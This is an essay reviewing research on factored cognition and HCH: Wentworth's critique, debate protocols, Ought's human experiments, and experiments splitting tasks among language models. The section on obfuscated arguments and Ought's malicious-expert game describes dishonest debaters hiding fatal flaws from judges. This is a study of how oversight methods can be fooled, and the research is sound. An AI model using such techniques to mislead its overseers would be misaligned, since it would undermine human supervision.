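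A worker sees only one page, so Fodor's argument seems to apply to every workspace in the tree. But a module's isolation is more or less permanent, while a worker with pointers can open any document and ask about anything. Pointers therefore solve the problem of access, though the worker still has to decide what to open.

The tree could use brute force. If the family's records hold a million facts, a million workers could each take one and ask whether it matters for the choice between car and train. Suppose one fact is that Uncle Karl had a hip operation in March, and another is that he lives just off the motorway. Neither seems relevant alone, but together they suggest driving, because the family could pick him up on the way to the birthday. To catch this, workers would have to look at about 500 billion pairs of facts. Some considerations need three or more facts, and there are about 170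 million billion sets of three.

A worker could avoid nearly all of this work by asking "Who else is going, and how will they get there?", which leads to Karl almost at once. But asking that question requires already having a sense of what tends to matter on family trips, and Fodor's point was that nobody can explain how people acquire that sense. Search engines and indexes can help, but somebody still has to choose what to search for.

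Fodor's argument doesn't prove that splitting is impossible. Each neuron responds only to the signals that reach it, yet people revise their beliefs in the light of distant facts. Fodor was arguing against parts with fixed limits on what information they can share, and he admitted that how people do this is a mystery. Some philosophers reply that even our highest thinking is done by modules, with language combining their results, or that we use shortcuts that only approximate an overall judgement. If we do use shortcuts, a tree only needs to match them, which is much easier than considering everything.

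### Where to make the cut

In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, the alignment researcher Wentworth (2020) retells a story by the designer Don Norman about a refrigerator with two controls, one labelled for the freezer and one for the fresh food. Norman could never get the temperatures right because the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments.

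If a different worker controls each compartment, then whenever one corrects the freezer's temperature, the fresh food gets too warm or too cold, and the other worker's correction then changes the freezer's temperature again. The task does split neatly into how much cold to produce and how to share it between the compartments, but that division isn't obvious from looking at two compartments and two labels. Wentworth uses the term "interface" for whatever translates between the structure of a system and the structure of what people want.

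People need interfaces with each other too. Wentworth once listened to a designer and an engineer argue for half an hour about moving one element to the top of a web page, though both wanted the same result. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up, so adding something at the top left everything else in place, but the engineer's software built them from the top down, so everything else moved.

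Wentworth argues that good interfaces to complicated systems are scarce, and that the pay of lawyers, accountants and programmers shows how much people will spend on such interfaces. In 2022 he used this argument against HCH, which he called an infinite bureaucracy. In his experience, most people in real bureaucracies mean well, but the bureaucracies still fail because people are bad at finding new ways to divide a problem. Anyone who could do this reliably would make a lot of money.

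An engineer who agreed with him described designing hardware in teams of about ten. The members had to keep explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the project, because the best fix for a problem with the laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The engineer was sure a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project.

Wei Dai, who has doubts of his own about HCH, thought that Wentworth was inferring too much from ordinary organisations. Economists usually explain the inefficiency of such organisations by their members' conflicting interests, which copies of H don't have. Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is a lack of information, which shared goals don't fix.

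Another participant supported Wentworth with a story from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. The residents already trusted each other. The price saved so much arguing because each of them could see from it how much a given risk mattered to the others. Wei Dai replied that working out such costs may be tedious, but a tree has unlimited free labour for tedious work.

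Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas a tree that uses one model at every node has to develop them only once, however large it grows. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if so much depended on this difference, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. He also agreed with Shah that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone, but he had doubts about large teams, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

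That is a substantial concession, because amplification starts with small teams. But a small team that talks all day is quite different from one whose members exchange one question and one answer. When someone observed that the most valuable start-ups nearly all have more than a hundred employees, Wentworth replied that a hundred people can of course do more than one person can. Factored cognition depends on whether they can still do so when each does only a small part of the job. Companies can't show this either way, because their employees stay for years and can walk over to each other's desks, but they do show that dividing work is hard even with those advantages.

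### Telling good advice from bad

Joe Collman thought Wentworth had shown only that a tree would be wasteful. Since labour in HCH is unlimited, the tree could devote 99% of its effort to checking, with rival teams that try different approaches and criticise each other's results. Wentworth replied that H can't delegate all of the checking, because people who hire experts often can't tell careful work from sloppy work. Someone who can't distinguish a real expert from an impressive fraud is also badly placed to choose an adviser on the subject, and would face the same difficulty in choosing someone to advise on advisers.

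This regress resembles the one with the viewer in the head, and it ends similarly, when it reaches a test that requires no expertise. Someone who can't play chess can find the better of two players by having them play each other, and a worker who knows nothing about factoring can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Christiano's transit system has no such test, because even once the trains are running, it takes an expert to say what caused the results.

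Frauds should be rare in HCH, because the only expert is a copy of H who has spent the allotted time on a narrower question. The usual danger is a copy who has honestly misunderstood something. If copies make mistakes independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority of three will be right about 97% of the time. But copies of one person could easily all misunderstand for the same reason, in which case asking three of them is no more reliable than asking one.

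Collman was fairly confident that a hand-picked team in the role of H, given a couple of weeks and access to the tree, would find safeguards at least as good as those its critics had thought of. Wentworth disagreed, because watching a tree at work doesn't reveal which questions have been left out. He saw no reason to expect the tree to fill in whatever dangers the team couldn't list beforehand. He admitted that everyone's own reasoning has the same limitation, though in that case there is nothing better to fall back on.

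This admission weakens his argument. People do notice questions they had overlooked, usually because someone with a different background raises them or because a prediction fails. Workers in a tree can learn from failed predictions if they can run experiments. It is harder to give them different backgrounds when they are all the same person, which is a good reason to prefer Collman's team to a single H.

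### Flaws that nobody can find

Workers who can check every step of an argument may still be unable to tell whether it is sound. Barnes and Christiano met this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. They countered several of the tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and decide later which meaning to defend, so Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination to pin the meaning down. But they reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no solution to this problem of "obfuscated arguments" and thought it might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

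Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. The number is actually the product of two enormous primes, so exactly one of the 1,000 statements is false. A computer can quickly establish that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the honest opponent knows that one of the statements is false, but finding it could take longer than anyone can wait. If the opponent has to name one statement, a guess will be right one time in a thousand.

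A judge who knew the quick test could ignore the debate, but most questions have no such test. Without one, the judge sees an argument in which every step looks fine and an opponent who insists that something is wrong but can't say where. An honest argument with a dishonest opponent might look the same. In HCH, the problem can arise even if no one is dishonest. A tree that searches through many arguments for a convincing one may find a flawed one like this, send its steps to 1,000 workers, and get no objections.

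In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem under certain conditions. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

In the example, the estimator can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. With 1,000 ranges, it then expects one false statement, so the argument fails to show that the number is prime. To save the argument, the prover would have to identify a range where 99.9% is clearly wrong, but the prover doesn't know where the factor is either. The estimator wins without finding the flaw because the prover can't improve on its probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest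 debater can win this way with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

Their proof assumes that true claims have "stable" arguments, roughly those whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of the parts. The argument from 1,000 ranges isn't stable. Even if the number really were prime, an estimator could say 99.9% for each range, and an honest prover who couldn't search the ranges couldn't show that the right figure was 100%. The prover would need another kind of argument, such as one with ten separate pieces of evidence, any six of which are enough. Nobody knows how many important truths have stable arguments.

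Also, when the prover is dishonest, the proof shows only that a good estimator of modest size exists, and training might not find it. One researcher admired the mathematics but thought it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that split tasks. That may be too dismissive, because the problem had looked hopeless when someone had to find the flaw, and the protocol removes that need. But plain HCH has no estimator, so someone would have to write that role into the workers' instructions.

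### Impossible, unaffordable or undiscovered

A task might resist being split because it is impossible to split, because splitting it takes too many resources, or because people haven't yet found a way to do it. Critics of factored cognition often argue for one of these explanations but conclude another.

Simulating a brain neuron by neuron would technically split any task, so "can't be split" has to mean that no division produces pieces people can understand and finish in the time allowed. Nobody has proved this of any important task. Yudkowsky's challenge comes closest to a proof, because a concept that takes a month to learn may have no one-day parts that are useful separately. One worker in the tree could still spend a month on such a concept, provided that somebody recognises it can't be divided further and there aren't too many like it.

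The main problem with obfuscated arguments and with reverse engineering Ramanujan is the amount of work required. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be hopelessly long in a form people can judge. If the human version needed the cube of the number of steps, a computation of a million steps would grow to $10^{18}$ steps, which would take eight billion people about four years at one step per second each. Distillation makes some of this extra work feasible, but not an unlimited amount. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a method ten times slower than its rivals would almost certainly be doomed. The work required can also fall suddenly when somebody has a better idea, such as saving answers for reuse.

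Wentworth's examples mostly show people failing to find a division that exists. Norman's refrigerator had a clean one, and so does 47 × 36, but someone who knows only Roman numerals and has to multiply XLVII by XXXVI will find the division much harder to see, because the notation doesn't line up the tens and units. People needed a better way of writing numbers before a child could do long multiplication. Wentworth accepts that many problems split well, including most of what factories do. But he worries that aligning AI involves a great many subproblems, and that a single subproblem people can't divide without missing something crucial could ruin the result.

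When workers in an experiment fail to split a task, any of these explanations could be correct. To tell them apart, an experimenter can give the same workers a division prepared by someone else. If they now succeed, all they lacked was the division. If they succeed but need a thousand times as long as one person working alone, the problem is the time that splitting takes. If they fail with every division anyone can think of, the task may be one that people can't split, though someone could still find a better division later.

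## What Ought's experiments with people found

Ought ran factored cognition experiments with people in 2018 and 2019. At first, participants had to divide problems themselves. In the last study, which appeared in January 2020, experts divided the material beforehand and participants only judged the pieces. Comparing the two designs gives some idea of whether people struggle with dividing a problem or with working on the pieces, although all the experiments were small.

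### Reading questions in ninety seconds

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, a web app in which people build a tree of questions together. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the participants already knew what amplification was and what it was for. They answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in all but one session. Every session except the last had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

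The software assigned work to people and held back each question until its sub-questions had answers. Ought had expected a person to do this scheduling, but it was harder than it looked.

The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, which is longer than a session, so the groups may have failed many questions only because they ran out of time. Even so, the method was roughly twelve times slower on a task that is easy to do alone. This doesn't rule out amplification, since distillation could remove the slowdown later, but it makes experiments expensive, because at the same rate a problem that takes one person a working day would keep a group busy for twelve.

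The few successes fit the weak form of the factored cognition hypothesis, since nobody could do five minutes of reading and thinking in 90 seconds. But they are only slight evidence for it, because someone who opens a new workspace every 90 seconds can see dozens in an hour and may piece together much of the original question. The participants also discussed strategy in a chat as they worked.

Ought mostly learned how to run such sessions. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. Participants had no settled norms for things like whether to hand back time they couldn't use. To save labour, Ought added "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time. Oracles answered the sub-questions that people could obviously split, and left everyone else the ones that people might not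 be able to. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the core difficulty.

### Ten-minute turns

In Relay, which Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought in the same months, programmers took turns on a problem instead of working in a tree. Each worked for ten minutes and then left notes and code for the next person. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a typical puzzle.

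Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, of which they solved four. The low number may partly reflect how little time each problem got. At ten minutes per attempt, the total was about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per problem on average. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, so they got at most 40 minutes. Many chains stopped after so little time that a single programmer might not have finished either.

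But long chains failed too. The longest had 41 players, who put in a total of almost seven hours. One wrong line of code remained to the end because it was hard to find in a ten-minute turn. One player later remembered spending the whole turn reading ten-page documents. That player made the most progress when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which somebody can do without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

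Ought gave several reasons not to treat these results as conclusive. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles on their own, so a chain might have failed for reasons unrelated to splitting up the work. Players needed several attempts to learn to use part of their turn to prepare the next player's, and most left before they learned this. They were also strangers, so they couldn't be sure that the code they inherited was sound. Finally, nobody rigorously compared the chains with people working alone.

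Relay also tested the effect of having very little time, but not of having limited information, which is the other difficulty in a tree. Its players could read the original puzzle and everything their predecessors had written. Workers in a tree have less to read, which should help with the ten-page documents but not with the bug, since a worker who notices a wrong result may have no access to the line that caused it.

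### Splitting the judging instead

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, which splits up the work of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging one. Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would now see two proposed answers and pick the better one.

One reason was the size of the trees. Any interesting task needed so many workspaces that Ought would have had to let oracles answer most of them and have an opponent pick out the branches most likely to fail, which would have made the experiment nearly an evaluation anyway. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. If an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability from small pieces of work.

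The remaining reason concerned training. A model that can't copy people's work exactly will make mistakes, and a collection of good examples doesn't show which mistakes matter most. A judge who compares answers provides that information.

These are good reasons, but the switch also changed what the experiments could show. In factored generation, workers with a few minutes each would have to build concepts that take months to learn. In factored evaluation, an expert has already learned those concepts, and the tree only has to distinguish an honest expert from a dishonest one. Success would show that a tree can supervise competence, but not whether it can produce competence itself.

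Ought built the task from album reviews in the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge has to say what a reviewer thinks of an album but may read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words, and so never sees the whole review. Two experts who have read it each propose an answer. One is honest, and the other tries to get a plausible wrong answer accepted. The judge can ask up to six questions. Both experts answer each question, and a new judge with the same reading limit decides whom to believe, asking further questions if necessary. No one may lie about what a quote says or where in the review it comes from, so every chain of questions can end in a quote the judge can trust.

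Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer likes the album but finds it too long, and the malicious expert says the reviewer adores it. When asked about its length, the malicious expert quotes "I didn't want it to end". The honest expert then has 650 characters to convince a judge that this sentence refers only to the opening song.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah explained the purpose of the malicious expert. If judges reliably chose the honest answer however strong the opponent was, that would be strong evidence that the rules reward honesty. Human players may not discover the best deceptions, so Ought gave the malicious side extra advantages to compensate.

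By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even for album reviews. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many players found tricks specific to these rules and this magazine. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategy full-time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

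In a strategy from Christiano and William Saunders, the judge always begins by asking the experts what procedure to use to choose between the answers, and then follows it. This is Stuhlmüller's question about approach again. One of the two experts is lying, so somebody must first judge the procedures they recommend.

The trees of sub-questions were still too big. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions for more than two months without reaching a top-level decision, so Ought let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest. Shah considered the work too exploratory to support any big conclusion, though he took the shortage of good strategies as a sign that human overseers will need training.

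### Forty-nine arguments about films

The judges in the January 2020 study had a much simpler job. For each argument, an expert at Ought read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by listing subclaims and supporting each one with quotes. A second expert picked out quotes that undermined each step.

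Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it. For comparison, Ought also tested arguments of depth 1, in which quotes support the main claim directly, and depth 0, in which the judge sees only the claim. Its analysis covers 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Arguments of depth 2 had about four steps on average, and every step had at least four judges.

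Ought combined the ratings with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its argument passes. The rule is sensible because one broken step can ruin an argument, but it makes true claims more likely to be rejected as their arguments get longer. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, a true claim with four steps is accepted about 66% of the time, and one with fifty steps only about once in 200.

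A step passed if the rating at a chosen percentile of that step's ratings was above a chosen threshold. Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| Depth | What a judge sees | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
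| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two further arguments.)

The top row shows how much the fitting contributes. Judges who saw only the claim were right about 20 of the 51 claims when they had to guess, but well-chosen settings raise their accuracy to 0.55. The bottom row's accuracy is clearly higher, but mostly because the tree rejected nearly everything, including 14 of the 24 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

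The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for factored cognition, because the hypothesis depends on further splitting being helpful. The tree judged 33 of 51 claims correctly at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Ought did not consider this enough to show a difference, and some of the depth-2 judges also had more text to read.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. The best settings for depth 2 let a step pass if nearly the lowest of its ratings was above 23%, so a single very doubtful judge could block a claim. This worked because the judges were trusting. Their average rating was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert knew the claim was false. Raising the threshold to 29% lowered the accuracy to 0.67. Using the median rating with a threshold of 75% lowered it to 0.55, no better than for judges who had seen no evidence.

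Ought then looked at individual mistakes, using a middle setting that accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes describe "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Ebert's review meant immature adults, and mentions that one of them has graduated from college. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quote and $t$ the whole review, the pattern is

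$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

Someone who reads only the quote will think the claim is probably true, but reading the whole review would convince them that it is almost certainly false. The second expert had only 200 characters of direct quotation to change a judge's mind. In cases like this, the evidence that outweighs the quote can be spread across a 5,000-character review, with no short passage containing enough of it.

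The experiment's rules partly caused this failure. The rebutting expert was allowed only quotes, so they could not write "They are adults, and one has a degree", a short claim that other judges could have checked against the review. Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with their own evidence, which might well have prevented the failure.

A second example is harder to fix. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Every subclaim looked relevant, and the judges didn't notice the gap. Overlooked gaps like this contributed to eight of the nine false claims that got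 through.

True claims could fail because their evidence was too diffuse. One review spends a paragraph on the small humiliations of a decent woman named Ruth, such as having a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her book. The reviewer doesn't say in any one sentence that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole leaves little doubt. Ought expected larger trees to handle such passages better. They might, if somebody summarised the paragraph and others checked the summary, but a checker who sees one sentence at a time would also miss the paragraph's overall effect.

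Experts had already divided the problem for these judges, who still did only moderately well. That is some evidence that working on fragments is hard in itself, but it isn't strong, because the divisions were often poor. Ought found that experts' mistakes in building the arguments contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims. On the other hand, the experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study and had been told to choose claims that suited depth-2 arguments, which should have made the task easier than usual.

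### Crowds with and without a plan

Crowdsourcing researchers had years of experience dividing work among strangers, usually with a workflow, a plan that breaks a job into small tasks and specifies them all in advance. Workflows can be good at collecting and organising information. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) described the Knowledge Accelerator, in which crowd workers each contribute a little to the answer to a question such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. Bosch, where co-author Ji Eun Kim was a researcher, was adapting it for diagnosis and repair. Good answers to a question like the one about drains already exist, and a worker can tell whether a tip is useful without knowing the other tips.

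Design and engineering work is harder to divide up in advance. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues that workflows constrain complex work because a plan written beforehand can't allow for what people discover after they start. A web designer, for example, might realise that the site needs a login page nobody had thought of. Other researchers have recruited online experts into teams that reorganise themselves as the work proceeds, and have used them for product design, software and games.

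A tree like Mosaic's is more flexible than a workflow, because each worker chooses sub-questions after seeing the question. But workers can change only what happens below them in the tree. A worker who realises that the question itself is misguided can say so in the reply, but this helps only if whoever reads it acts on it.

Isolation also rules out communication between workers, one of the standard remedies for poor work. According to *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers, designers get more varied answers by giving several workers the same task or by letting workers communicate. Ought did the first by assigning at least four judges to every step. Letting the judges talk might have reduced their disagreements, but they would have pooled their fragments, so the experiment would no longer have tested judges with so little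 context.

### What the results prove

Wentworth, who had compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, thought that Relay confirmed what anyone who has worked in a company already knows. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. If all four solutions came about this way, they are not evidence for splitting. But on at least one puzzle, players quickly built on earlier work and reached the right answer in three attempts.

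Shah had predicted the difficulty before anyone played. He expected a relay to need more than 50 times as long as he would need alone for one hard puzzle, or over 250 hours of work split among 1,500 people. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, and would have been even more hopeful if each player had half an hour. He and Wentworth therefore interpreted the result differently even though they agreed about what would happen. Shah thought the players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol beforehand.

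Ought's choice of tasks also makes failure hard to interpret. It liked ambitious tests, such as the textbook exercises, because success would have been strong evidence that the approach could work. Failure is much weaker evidence against the approach, since a bigger tree or better software might still succeed. Critics can fairly object that if the hypothesis is tested only in this way, no result could refute it.

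Mosaic and Relay together took just under 100 hours of participants' time, whereas two levels of assistants in Ought's own thought experiment would work for about 2,500 hours. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence for or against the strong form of the hypothesis. They do count against the hope that clever people would learn to split problems within a few sessions, or by playing a game that rewards this skill.

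Ought's chief operating officer, writing as jungofthewon, called trading real-life examples for and against splitting an "endless and uninteresting game" and thought it more useful to ask how the field could learn better from its results, for instance through preregistration, in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data. Wentworth replied that real companies supply far more evidence than any experiment, and far more cheaply. They do, but a company can't hold its staff and projects fixed while changing only how much each person is allowed to read. The 2020 study could have done that, and preregistered thresholds would have made its accuracy figures much easier to trust.

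Evans (2020) announced that study to other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai replied that the experiments did "not seem very conclusive" and asked whether more were coming. Ought had written that it wanted to try arguments five levels deep and claims about whole collections of books, but *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* reports that it had already ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019.

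Ought turned to building Elicit, a tool for forecasts that rest more on human judgement than on data. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising can split the question into forecasts of its revenue with and without the advertisements. At first users did most of this work themselves, but Ought planned for software to suggest more and more of the steps. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still counts factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate among "yet unproven approaches", and explains that human work is too expensive for reasoning on the scale Ought wanted. Elicit later became a research assistant based on language models, and Ought spun it off as an independent company, which raised $9 million.

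## What splitting work among language models has shown

Unlike people, language models are cheap enough to use a million times on one problem. Isolating them also takes no effort, because each new call starts with only the text in its prompt. Researchers have therefore split far larger tasks among models than Ought could among people.

Many of these experiments tell us little about factored cognition, however, because a system can have many workers without any of them working on a fragment. Three questions help to sort the results:

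1. How little did each worker see? Someone who reads the whole problem isn't in the position of a worker in HCH.
2. Who chose the decomposition? If the researchers did, success shows that models can do the pieces, but not that they could have found them.
3. How well did one undivided model do with the same amount of computation? Ten workers may beat one simply because they do ten times as much work.

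### Early experiments

In 2021 the research group EleutherAI gave OpenAI's GPT-3 arithmetic expressions such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)). When GPT-3 had to answer immediately, it got 15% of the simplest expressions right and under 2% of those with three levels of nesting. When the prompt showed it how to work outwards from the innermost bracket, the figures rose to 66% and 17%. But GPT-3 wrote all the steps in one context, so the experiment shows that writing out the steps helps but doesn't test dividing them among isolated workers.

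EleutherAI also ran a real tree, in which separate calls evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions. Accuracy rose from 3% to 22% for the simplest functions, but even with the tree it was only 0.9% for functions with three levels, because one wrong value usually makes the result wrong. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, GPT-3 scored about 22% even when it worked in steps, while guessing would score 20%. Unlike the arithmetic tasks, the word problems didn't come with a procedure for solving them, so GPT-3 had to find one for each problem.

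In the same year, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries. This let a model that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words, cover a whole novel. OpenAI reported that the results matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books, so Sandlund (2026) is generous in calling them competitive with human summaries in *Trained Agentic Context Management*.

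Answering sub-questions in isolation may make a model's written reasoning more useful to a supervisor, as Ought had hoped. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared models that reasoned in a single context with models that answered each sub-question in a separate one. The models with separate contexts gave somewhat fewer correct answers, but their answers depended more on the reasoning they had written down.

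In Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), language models did the reading and people decided how to split the work. When a program of model calls went wrong, people looked for the step that had failed and split it further. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on the task of describing the placebo used in a clinical trial.

### A million moves without a mistake

A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will practically never complete a million steps without a mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the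 whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell quickly to zero with more.

Meyerson and colleagues had each worker choose a single move. The worker receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The next worker starts from that position. To catch mistakes, the system gives the same move to several workers, adding more until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other.

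Suppose that each worker is right with probability $p$, that they make mistakes independently, and that all the mistaken ones give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and a task of $s$ moves finishes without a mistake with probability

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If $p$ is 99%, a lead of two votes still leaves about one wrong move in 10,000, or more than a hundred over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, about one move in 970,000 is wrong, and the run succeeds 34% of the time. With a lead of four, it succeeds 98.9% of the time. Going from three to four raises the average number of answers per move by about a third, from 3.1 to 4.1. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

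Voting also depends on the pieces being small. If each worker had to write 1,000 moves, only about one in 23,000 would get the whole list right, and the system would have to collect a huge number of lists before two correct ones matched.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that got well under 1% of single moves wrong. When each move needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the model solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

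The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, with two attempts at each, the model never got the same move wrong both times, which is encouraging. But in the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and on some others the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding badly formatted answers and very long ones, since answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

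More votes cannot help when most workers make the same mistake. If 60% of them favour the same wrong move, voting until one move leads by three will select the wrong one 77% of the time, which is worse than asking one worker. One such error would probably ruin the whole run.

The thin workers in this experiment saw very little, but their prompts contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They did not give an undivided model the same amount of computation for comparison, and a short computer program can solve the puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that small errors need not add up as a tree grows, provided that each step has a definite answer that most workers get right. It is harder to vote on which approach to take, because two workers with good plans will rarely write the same one.

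In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues let workers propose ways to split large multiplications and vote on the proposals. They call the results promising, but say it is still unknown whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or none that is practical to find.

### Documents behind a pointer

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system much closer to Ought's trees. They store a long document in a programming environment and tell the model only how long the document is, how it begins and how to access the rest. In Ought's terms, the model receives a pointer to the document. The top-level model then decides how to divide the work by writing code that can read parts of the document and call other models, even in a loop over thousands of passages.

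The depth of recursion is the number of levels below the top model. At depth 0, the model can search the document with code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can also call ordinary language models, and at depth 2 the models it calls can use code and call others in turn.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on OOLONG, a set of questions about long lists taken as a whole, such as whether one kind of entry is more common than another. The model has to classify nearly every entry to answer. They also made a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-5, which called the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and for the open model Qwen3-Coder.

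| | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one context | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The top row is not a fair baseline for the trees, because GPT-5 at depth 3 cost more than twice as much as GPT-5 reading the whole list. Depth 0 is a better comparison because it also gives one model a pointer and a programming environment. On OOLONG-Pairs, depth 0 scored 43.9 at an average of 69 cents per question, while depth 3 scored 76 at 39 cents. This is some of the best evidence that splitting helps, because the tree scored much higher for less money and the model chose the splits itself.

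On other tasks, helpers added little beyond what the pointer provided. In one benchmark, the answer to each question is in a few of 1,000 documents. GPT-5 answered 88% correctly at depth 0, without helpers, and 91% to 92% with them. An ordinary coding agent that had the documents in a file got 94%. If only a few passages matter, one worker can find and read them all.

Greater depth lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on both versions of OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent syntax errors, since every extra level of code gave it more chances to fail. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the system with two other open models and found that depth 2 never beat depth 1 and usually did worse. Kimi K2 scored 87% on OOLONG when it read the whole list, 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. Wang used only 20 questions in each condition, so the difference between the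 two depths is about one question, but the drop from 87% is harder to dismiss. A model that can already handle the whole text may do worse when it has to split it.

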